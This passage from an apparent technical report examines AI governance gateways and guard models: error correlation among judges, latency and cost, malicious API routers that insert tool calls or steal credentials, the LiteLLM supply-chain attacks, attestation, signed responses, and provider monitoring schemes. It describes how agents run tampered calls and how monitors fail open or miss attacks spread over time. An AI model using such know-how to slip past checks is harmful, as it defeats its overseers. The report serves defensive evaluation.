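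Research on other tasks also finds that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. These percentages can't be used directly in the two-check formula. Two guards that can only allow or block will always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong about a call, so the formula depends on how often both fail on the same call.

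Other studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. An average correlation of about 0.2 between judges is enough to cause this loss. On a safety dataset, the equivalent was 2.9 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

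Instead of taking a majority vote, a panel can let any one judge block. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A layer in which any one judge can block acts on correct verdicts that the majority would outvote, but it also acts on every judge's false alarms.

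### Delay

Delays range from microseconds for exact rules to seconds for large models. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) timed a policy engine with 32 rules. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% took less than 20, so evaluating rules is unlikely to be the bottleneck. But Tallam simulated both the agent and the systems that would carry out the decisions, so the timings exclude network traffic and the work of applying decisions to real data, and don't show how long a complete layer would take. The engine also took longer when one party had delegated authority to the agent than when four had, which is odd because longer chains of delegation should mean more work.

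*BACGUARD* (2026) describes a more complete guard, which stops users of a web service from reaching other people's data. It uses rules to decide on requests in about a millisecond, and uses a model only to check responses. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) and *Jev-Guard* (2026) report timings of specialised guard models, measured by the models' developers, and Ge timed general-purpose models as judges. The table also shows each delay multiplied by 40, which is the total delay for an agent that has to wait for a check before each of 40 actions.

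| Check | One check | 40 checks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules, engine alone (Tallam) | 5–15 microseconds | Under 1 millisecond |
| Exact rules on web requests (*BACGUARD*) | About 1 millisecond | 40 milliseconds |
| Small guard model (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*) | 14–33 milliseconds | 0.6–1.3 seconds |
| Full review of an agent's action (*Jev-Guard*) | 240–250 milliseconds | About 10 seconds |
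| General-purpose model as judge (Ge) | 0.5–2.2 seconds | 19–87 seconds |
| Two judges in a row (Ge) | 2.7–3.0 seconds | About 2 minutes |

These comparisons are rough because the tests used different machines and tasks. Even the same model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, took 14.3 milliseconds in one software configuration and 32.75 in another.

Much of a judge's delay comes from writing. Ge asked each judge for a verdict and a one-sentence reason. Limiting Qwen3.5-9B to 10 tokens of output instead of 50 cut its median delay from 1,981 to 303 milliseconds, and it still caught 96.3% of attacks instead of 96.5%. The company would save over a second and a half per check but usually lose the explanation from its log. In Ge's test of a complete pipeline, the judge took about 966 of the 980 milliseconds. Isolating the program, checking its credentials and writing the log accounted for only about 18. (The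 figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly.)

Median times also don't show how long the slowest calls take. GPT-4o-mini took a median of 1.1 seconds on English calls, but the slowest 1% took at least 3.7 seconds. An agent that makes 40 checks has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one call that slow.

Running checks in parallel saves time, but the layer still has to wait for the slowest one before it can allow the call. Three checks that take 5, 250 and 900 milliseconds need 1,155 milliseconds in sequence and 900 in parallel. Speeding up the two faster checks would not shorten the parallel time. A gateway can also check a prompt while the main model is already answering it, which hides most of the delay, though the company pays for any answer it discards. This does not work for actions such as making a payment or deleting a file, which must not start until the check finishes.

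For some agents, delay is the biggest problem. In the tests on embodied agents, the RoboSafe guard made safe tasks take 20 times as long. Llama Guard, which checked plans as text, was the only guard that shortened safe tasks, to 0.91 of their original time. This may be because it wrongly flagged about 18% of safe plans, causing some agents to stop early.

### Availability

If an application needs both the gateway and the provider to work, and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply. Two services that each run 99.9% of the time are both available $0.999 \times 0.999 = 99.8\%$ of the time, which doubles expected downtime from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. Adding an equally reliable guard model on a third company's API would raise downtime to about 26 hours. A layer that fails open, letting requests through when it is down, avoids the extra downtime.

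A gateway can reduce downtime by switching to a second provider when the first one fails. Two providers with independent failures and 99.9% availability each would both be down for only about 30 seconds a year. The gateway would then cause nearly all the downtime, so the company would need a backup for it too. After a switch, a different model answers, so the company should test its rules on that model in advance.

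### What it costs to run

Staff time can easily cost more than the guard model. If each check in the million-call example reads 2,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, the guard would cost $400. If a reviewer who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes on each of the 10,890 flags, the review would take about 545 hours and cost about $21,800, or $24 for each real violation caught. If the million calls are a month's traffic, the review would occupy three or four people full time.

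Reducing false alarms is therefore often worth more than finding a cheaper guard. A company could also review only a sample of the flags, but that would leave many wrongful blocks uncorrected.

Some judges create more review work than others. Yang's judges could allow an action, block it or send it to a person for review. An OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 violations to a person, while the others each sent between 2 and 17. If reviewers catch every violation the OpenAI judge sends them, its miss rate is only 1.4%, by far the lowest in the group. If nobody reviews those cases, its miss rate is 9.8%, similar to the others. A company that buys such a judge for its accuracy therefore also has to pay for reviewers.

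Long agent tasks raise the cost of running guard models and storing logs, because an agent often resends the whole conversation with each model call. If each of 40 steps adds 1,000 tokens, a guard that rereads everything processes 820,000 tokens over the task. A guard that reads only the new text processes 40,000, but it may miss an attack spread over several steps. A log that stores every request in full grows in the same way. Storage is a minor expense for short calls, since a million 10-kilobyte records take up only 10 gigabytes, but an agent's full history can be hundreds of times larger than one such record.

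Some gateway vendors say their products save money by reusing answers to repeated questions and sending easy requests to cheaper models. The savings depend on how often a company's users ask the same thing, and a fair calculation would subtract the cost of review. BACGUARD reports that applying rules first and using small models for the remaining decisions cost much less than relying on larger models and worked about as well. Its main test used one deliberately insecure practice application.

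### Broken features and retesting

A gateway can make some of a provider's features unusable. For example, users lose the built-in web search if the gateway refuses provider-run tools, and they lose streaming if it holds back answers for checking. Providers also commonly give a discount when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed and cached, and a gateway that inserts changing text near the start can lose that discount. In one of Yang's test runs, 95 million of the 114 million input tokens came from such a cache.

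The company or its vendor also has to update the gateway when a provider changes its API. For instance, Anthropic's new ban on temperature settings could break a gateway that adds one to every request. The fix has to be quick, because every application behind the gateway would fail at once.

Updates to a guard model are harder to notice because nothing visibly breaks. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 violations and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions. Its successor, Sonnet 5, missed 95 violations but flagged only 4 harmless actions. A company that upgraded would have seen far fewer complaints about false blocks while more than four times as many violations got through. Differences in how Yang presented the cases probably mattered too, because an earlier run, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, wrongly flagged only 6 harmless actions. Companies therefore need to retest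 after changing a guard's instructions as well as after changing the model.

The model can also change without the customer asking. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but the older Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each call. A gateway should log that name for both its guard model and the main model.

Retesting requires tokens and labelled examples, and finding enough examples is often harder than paying for the tokens. Yang's main run with three judges produced about 3,650 verdicts and used 26 million input tokens, including cached text. To measure a miss rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, a tester needs about 380 known violations. Measuring a false-positive rate of around 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 harmless calls. A gateway can supply these from its own traffic, but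 somebody has to confirm that they are harmless. A set of 379, like Yang's, cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%, a difference of almost 10,000 false blocks in the million-call example.

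## The layer as a security and privacy risk

A company that installs a gateway creates a single point where someone can read, steal or change its AI traffic. Every prompt, answer and tool call passes through the gateway, which usually also holds the company's provider keys. A dishonest operator or an attacker who breaks in could misuse all of this.

### Why the client cannot tell

The customer's software connects to a gateway or router because someone has entered its address in place of the provider's. The intermediary decrypts every call and holds the full text before passing it on, so encryption does not hide anything from it.

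*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, besides the conversation, that text includes the results of an agent's earlier tool calls and any credentials that appear in them. A malicious router can copy a password without changing anything, which leaves no trace for the client to find. It can also rewrite a tool call on the way back, for example by changing the address from which the agent downloads a program. The agent software accepts the altered call because the format is still correct and it never receives the original for comparison.

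Checking the router's certificate doesn't help, because a certificate proves only that the client reached the router it chose. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that no provider uses cryptography to protect a response all the way from the model to the client.

Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of that paper, repeats its example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, the aggregator uses the routing service OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards the call to the company running the model. Everyone on this route can read and alter the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

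### What routers on the open market did

Liu and colleagues measured how often routers abuse their position. They bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through online shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They tested each router in four steps:

1. They opened an account and obtained a key.
2. They ran a coding agent through the router in an isolated environment, on tasks that involved running commands, installing software and editing files.
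3. They carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified each as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service and a cryptocurrency wallet in the traffic, to see whether anyone would use them later.

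| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

These counts are probably too low. One router did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, and another attacked only agents that ran commands without asking a person and worked in particular programming languages. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may have attacked only under conditions that the researchers never met. A router that had copied a password but not yet used it would also have appeared safe.

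The study can't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. One of the 28 paid routers was malicious (3.6%), but with so few routers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%, a range that includes the 2% found among the free ones.

The study is good evidence of what an intermediary can do, but not of how often company gateways do it. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. A marketplace reseller may be anonymous and have no contract with the user, whereas a company knows who runs its gateway and can sue a vendor that steals from it.

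Two further experiments showed how an apparently harmless router can expose its users. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in groups where router operators share credentials, and other people used it to process 100 million tokens. They also set up badly secured relay servers as decoys. Other routing services began sending traffic through these servers, probably without their users' knowledge. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

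### Whether coding agents notice

Liu and colleagues' test of agent software showed that altered tool calls arrived in a form the software accepted, but not that they ran. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether such calls would run. They built a router that replayed a model's recorded answers and inserted one malicious tool call into each run. They wrote 400 malicious calls and tried each on three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

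Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls, whether the router crudely replaced the whole answer or rewrote the explanation to match the inserted command. Stricter built-in settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it relied on an instruction in the prompt, so the inserted commands still ran. Some agents had an automatic review mode, but the review requests also went through the malicious router.

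Users might not notice the inserted calls from the results. In a test with four underlying models, the calls reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues then added two kinds of check to Claude Code. An allowlist permitted only listed web addresses and software packages, and a separate model reviewed each proposed call. The reviewing models connected directly to their providers, so the router could not alter their verdicts. The ranges below cover four ways of inserting the call.

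| Added check | Malicious calls stopped | Share of blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

The last column would be much worse in ordinary use, where malicious calls are far rarer than in this test.

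Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar allowlist. It blocked every malicious call in their main test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But all those attacks used an unlisted address or package, which is what the allowlist checks for. The allowlist failed every time against an attacker who knew about it. Fu and colleagues' attacks were more varied, and 123 of the 400 created or edited files, which need not involve an outside address.

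Fu and colleagues' study is also limited because it used only three tasks and left out the setting in which a person approves each command. A careful person might have caught some of the inserted calls, though probably fewer of those that came with a matching explanation.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An honest operator can also unknowingly run malicious software. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source package and gateway that connects programs to many model providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

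Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. The best-supported explanation comes from LiteLLM's two leading executives, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*. The company's automated release process ran the security scanner Trivy, which attackers had already compromised, without fixing its version. The scanner shared an environment on the build service CircleCI with the rest of the process, so it could read the long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. The attackers stole those credentials and published the malicious versions. This was Dholakia and Jaff's understanding at the time, while the security firm Mandiant was still helping them confirm it.

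PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, and Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, call the Trivy compromise the root cause. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft on GitHub Actions rather than CircleCI. But Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* also points to CircleCI, and LiteLLM's executives are better placed to know which build service held their credentials.

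Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the LiteLLM compromise to dependency confusion, as do Liu and colleagues. In that attack, a build system downloads a public package in place of a private one with the same name. That doesn't fit the evidence, because the attackers had a real publishing token and released their versions under LiteLLM's own name.

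The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers who ran the gateway from its official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were not affected, because the image specified the exact version of each component. Liu and colleagues cite the incident as an example of large-scale tool-call tampering. The attackers' code could perhaps have been used for tampering, but LiteLLM describes only credential theft.

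The damage from the LiteLLM supply chain attack is uncertain. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimates the attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK stressed that exposure does not prove compromise. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) adds that the firm reconstructed its figures and that they need independent verification.

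Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on October 21. This time the malicious version reached both PyPI and the official Docker images, where it stayed for about two and a half hours. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens to submit and approve the release. The tokens belonged to three engineers, according to *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026). The attackers used one account to start the release, another to approve it and the third to delete records of their actions.

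LiteLLM believes that the tokens came from the logs of its own gateway. The company ran an internal copy of the gateway that was reachable from the public internet, and found an account there that it did not recognise. It had also seen Claude Code include users' GitHub tokens in its responses, and a gateway that logs full responses would have stored them. The investigation was still under way, but if LiteLLM is right, attackers used its gateway logs to put malicious code into a product that many companies use.

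### The pooled record of prompts

A gateway's log can become one of the most sensitive databases a company has. Employees paste contracts, source code and medical details into chatbots, and a gateway connected to the company's login system records who wrote what. Auditing, guard models and testing all require some of this text, but it is also valuable to thieves.

The log can also undo the benefit of a privacy agreement with the provider. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after answering. If the customer's gateway stores them for a year, a record still exists. If a vendor hosts the gateway, another outside company may hold that record, and its support staff may be able to read it.

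False alarms expose private text too. In the earlier example of a million calls, reviewers would read the text of 9,990 harmless ones, including messages their colleagues thought nobody would see.

An employer may also use the log for other purposes. A company might install a gateway to stop card numbers from leaking, then search the log to find out who is looking for another job or which employees rely on a chatbot for basic tasks. The gateway does not prevent this, because the company writes its rules and controls its log. Data-protection law limits such uses in many places. The company can also record every search and require a second person to approve any search by name. Without such limits, employees may move their private questions, and some of their work, to a chatbot on their phones, outside the gateway's protection.

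Courts and investigators can demand records that a company holds. Suppose a dismissed employee sues, and the log shows that her manager asked a chatbot how to justify firing her for being pregnant. The log would help the court reach the right decision. But a broad demand for records could also expose questions from employees who had nothing to do with the case. A company can't hand over text it never stored, but once a dispute begins, it may have a legal duty not to delete what it has.

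The best protection is to store less. A company can remove passwords and card numbers before writing to the log, delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks, and keep the full text only of calls that the gateway blocked or held. But if the gateway allows a harmful call, investigators cannot re-examine it after the company deletes the text.

A publicly mandated layer would have this problem on a much larger scale. A log of a whole population's conversations with chatbots would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and a government could use it to find critics of the government. Such a layer would need strict limits on what it stores as well as on what it blocks.

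### What each remedy proves

Four remedies address different parts of these risks.

| Risk | Running the gateway oneself | Responses signed by the provider | Attested gateway | Tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside operator copies secrets | Prevents it, if no other router follows | No help | Prevents it | No help |
| An outside operator alters a tool call | Prevents it, if no other router follows | Client can detect it | Prevents it | Helps trace it afterwards |
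| An update contains malicious code | No help | Client can detect altered calls, but not theft | Client can refuse the new version | Helps trace it afterwards |
| Someone edits old records | No help | No help | No help | Others can detect it |

**Running the gateway in-house** removes the outside operator, but the company still depends on whoever writes the software. Both the LiteLLM attacks and ordinary bugs show this. In August 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let any authenticated user make the gateway send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes it as one of eleven LiteLLM vulnerabilities added to a public database of Python security flaws on October 1.

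A company that stayed on an older version would have avoided both malicious releases, but might also have missed the August fix. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. A similar wait makes sense for its users, except for urgent security fixes. Even if a company runs a gateway, outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of what it does.

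**Signed responses** would let a client check that a tool call came from the provider unaltered. The provider would sign the response with a private key, and the client would verify the signature with the matching public key before running the call. Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a random number chosen by the client, which stops a router from reusing an old signed response. In April 2026, they knew of no major provider that offered this, and the MCP standard did not include it. Google returns a signed token with a model's reasoning, but customers cannot use it to verify a tool call.

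A signature cannot protect a password in the prompt, since the router reads the prompt before the provider signs anything. The proposed list also omits the prompt, so a router could change the user's question and pass on a genuine, signed answer to the altered question. Adding a hash of the prompt to the signed text would let the client detect this.

Signing would also complicate legitimate governance. If a gateway removes a customer's name from an answer, the provider's signature no longer matches the text. For tool calls, the simplest solution is for the gateway to allow, hold or block them without rewriting them. A gateway that has to change text could pass on both the signed original and its own signed version, but the original would still contain the customer's name.

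**Attested hardware** can prove which program handles the traffic. It uses an enclave, a part of a processor that isolates a program even from the administrator of the machine. Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS this way:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the program inside the enclave.
2. It signs a statement containing that hash and the key for the current connection.
3. A small program on the client's side compares the hash with that of a version somebody has audited.
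4. The client sends its prompt only if the two match.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, AEGIS blocked every kind of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, and added about six milliseconds to each request. Its code for handling plain text is 851 lines long. To see whether outsiders could audit that code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten.

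The proof confirms that the enclave is running the audited program, but that program may have flaws. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, the number of tokens and which account is making the call. The design also depends on the provider being honest and on nobody being able to extract secrets by physically probing the hardware or measuring its behaviour.

AEGIS works by passing messages on unchanged, which is a bigger obstacle for governance. A governance layer has to inspect messages and sometimes stop them, so its rules would also need to run inside the enclave. The program would stay small enough to audit if it used a short list of exact rules, but a guard model would add billions of parameters that nobody could fully verify, even though attestation could identify them.

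Some attested gateways already exist, though Xie and colleagues say that they contain more code and that the client can verify them only after sending its text. As of May 2026, Ansari had found no equivalent attestation for calls to Google's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models, so a customer can verify some gateways but not which model answered.

**Tamper-evident logs** show whether someone has changed a record after writing it. In the simplest version, each entry comes with a hash that also depends on the previous one:

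$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two. If someone changes entry 500, hash 500 and every later hash change. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so somebody outside that person's control has to keep a copy of a recent hash. More elaborate logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so an auditor can confirm that a particular entry is in a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes.

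Such a log cannot show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, or that the gateway recorded every call. Liu and colleagues found their version useful only after an attack, for tracing what had happened. It used about 1.26 kilobytes of storage per entry, or 1.26 gigabytes for a million calls.

A log that nobody can alter also prevents a company from deleting private text stored in it. The company can instead put only hashes of the text in the log and keep the text itself in separate storage that allows deletion. Ordinary hashes don't protect short, predictable texts such as card numbers, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents that, as long as the company doesn't store the key with the log.

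The copy outside the administrators' control matters most when the attacker has an administrator's access. In October, LiteLLM's attackers deleted the workflow records, leaving investigators less to examine. Investigators could have used hashes held elsewhere to detect that records were missing, but they would have needed a second copy to see what the records contained.

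## Interfaces providers have opened to customers' own checks

A customer can check its AI traffic without a gateway if the provider cooperates. Some companies now let a customer's own system approve an agent's actions, and others let the customer store the records that the provider's safety monitoring needs. The customer then doesn't have to run a server that holds all its keys and prompts. But the company that opens the interface decides what the customer receives and can do with it. The arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who detects a violation, who decides what happens next and who holds the data.

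### Copilot Studio's one-second check

Organisations that build agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can require those agents to consult an outside threat detection system before using a tool. That system can be the organisation's own software, a security vendor's product or Microsoft Defender.

In an example from Microsoft's documentation for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer named John Doe. The agent has looked up his address, but the proposed email also has an attacker's address in the blind-copy field. The check has four steps:

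1. The agent chooses the email tool and fills in the addresses, but does not run it yet.
2. It sends the proposed call to the outside system, together with the user's message, recent chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, and the identities of the agent and the user. It can also include its own explanation of why it chose the tool.
3. The outside system applies the customer's rules and replies with "allow" or "block". It can add a reason, in this case the unapproved address.
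4. Microsoft's software runs the tool or skips it.

Unlike an ordinary proxy for tool calls, the outside system also receives the conversation that led to the call. The agent's explanation for the call may help too, though it may not be the real reason.

The outside system can only reply with allow or block. It cannot delete the attacker's address and let the rest of the email go out. It also cannot hold a €620 refund while a manager reviews it, because it has one second to answer. It would have to block the refund, and someone would have to restart the task after the manager agreed.

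The outside system can inspect what a tool returned only when the agent proposes another tool call. If the agent opens a web page that contains hidden instructions, the model reads them before the outside system does. The outside system can still block a harmful action that follows. But if the agent only writes a misleading answer to the user, the system doesn't check it because the agent hasn't proposed a tool call.

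If the outside system takes longer than 1,000 milliseconds to respond, the agent runs the tool as if the system had allowed it. This rules out some slower checks. In Ge's tests, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on English calls took longer than this limit. Exact rules and small guard models should usually be fast enough.

Microsoft's guide for administrators contradicts itself about what happens when the outside system is late. It describes a setting that can block the query if the system is late or returns an error, though the default is "allow". A note further down the page states, with no exception, that the agent goes ahead if it has no decision after one second. The guide describes a preview version, so Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since. A customer can find out by making a test detector wait two seconds and watching whether the tool runs.

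The interface also covers only agents in which a model chooses the tools, so Copilot Studio skips the check for its "classic" agents. An administrator can disconnect the outside system at any time. While connected, the system receives copies of conversations, which its operator may store in another country and under different terms from Microsoft's.

Under this arrangement, the customer writes the rules, and the customer's system detects violations and decides how to respond. Microsoft enforces the decisions, so the customer depends on Microsoft to call that system before every action and obey its answer, which is Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

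### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's arrangement grew out of a dispute about stored data. The company stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to these models and their answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires longer storage. The rule applies even when a customer reaches the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

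Anthropic's stated reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests and accounts. In a report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

Anthropic's 30-day data retention created a practical problem for banks and law firms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a regulated company would have had to tell its clients that Anthropic now held their data, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Many of these companies accepted that somebody should review suspicious traffic, but wanted the reviewers to be their own staff, who were already cleared to read privileged legal documents or drug-safety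 reports. The article also notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" without showing why that period should be 30 days.

OpenAI, a competitor, added to the pressure on August 19 by previewing a monitoring system that would not require it to retain customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly contrasted the two companies' policies.

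Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards less than two weeks later, on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design that Anthropic worked out with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. As a stopgap, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications, but Anthropic still ran its real-time classifiers and enforced its usage policy. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that the 30-day rule remained in force for everyone else.

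### From a stored record to a Safety Case

Suppose a criminal steals a bank's Claude key and uses it to plan an intrusion through hundreds of small requests, each of which looks like routine programming. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in place, this happens:

1. Each request first passes through Anthropic's real-time safeguards, which, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the new system does not replace.
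2. The service writes an encrypted record to storage in the bank's own cloud account. The record can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. The bank controls the encryption keys, the access policy and the audit log.
3. Anthropic's detection software scans the stored records for patterns across requests. Metz describes these as occasional 15-minute scans.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the bank can retrieve from its storage or through API. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the case contains no prompts or answers.
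5. The bank's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement, apparently the bank Wells Fargo, says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The customer does not write the detection rules. Anthropic's software looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. A bank would have to enforce its own rules, such as those about refunds or client confidentiality, elsewhere.

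In September, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to the customer, whose staff would "take it from there". Later accounts describe a larger role for Anthropic. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert, though without the related data. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, adds that a Safety Case lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, and that customers should plan to respond within seven days. Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy, and a customer would be wise to ask in advance what happens if its response is late or Anthropic doesn't believe it.

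A good reason for Anthropic to receive the alert is that a warning sent only to the company would achieve nothing if the company's own management were misusing Claude.

It is less clear what the customer's investigators can read. Abdullahi writes that they review the flagged transcripts, but Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly because they are in a protected format. Perhaps investigators use the identifiers to find the same conversations in the logs of their own applications or gateway. In that case, a company that kept no such logs would have little more than a list of identifiers and stored reasoning it can't read.

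On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud host operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also names the host as the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic has that role on its own API and on Microsoft Foundry. Using Bedrock or Google Cloud therefore keeps the bank's text further from Anthropic, but Amazon and Google aren't neutral reviewers, since they make money by selling access to Claude.

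The scans work on stored records, so they find an attack after Claude has answered at least some of the requests. They can help the bank cancel a stolen key sooner, but can't stop the first damaging command. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not said how long a period of traffic the software analyzes at once. An attacker who spread the steps over a longer period might go undetected.

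### How far the rollout has come

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on November 23, for eligible organisations only. Customers can use the system through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry, which Anthropic promised in September, is not yet available.

On Anthropic's platform, the beta covers requests to the Messages API, the main interface for sending text to Claude. According to Abdullahi, it leaves out uploaded files, batch job results, code-execution containers and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. It also excludes workspaces set up for US health-privacy law. The system may therefore not cover the traffic that matters most to a hospital or a company with hosted agents.

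Customers who do qualify still have to retain the data for 30 days. The Stack reported in September that they could apply their own retention policies, but according to Metz's more specific November account, the requirement has moved to the customer's cloud.

Anthropic does not charge for the system, and it expects the storage fees to be insignificant. Staff time is likely to cost more, because somebody has to investigate each case within a week. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the press reports on the beta include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so a customer can't yet estimate how many investigators it will need. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe took part in the private testing and may know more.

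### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions of its system, Private Safety Processing. In the first, the customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In the second, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both versions, OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together, and its staff cannot read the text.

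When these systems detect a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to take action against the customer. Customers can investigate using the information in their own systems. If they appeal, they can send OpenAI the relevant text.

This protects privacy well until there is a dispute. OpenAI could restrict an account because of a label without any of its staff having read the conversation behind it. If the label were a false alarm, a law firm would have to either accept the restriction or show OpenAI its client's documents.

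Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception to the ban on human review. OpenAI keeps them for its staff to examine, even under zero data retention, because the law requires it to report such material.

By November, OpenAI's developer documentation had added further conditions. A customer who wants zero data retention with Private Safety Processing must set up its own storage and meet extra technical requirements. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It can then do one of two things:

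- **Private Retention.** OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff don't review the text unless the law requires them to.
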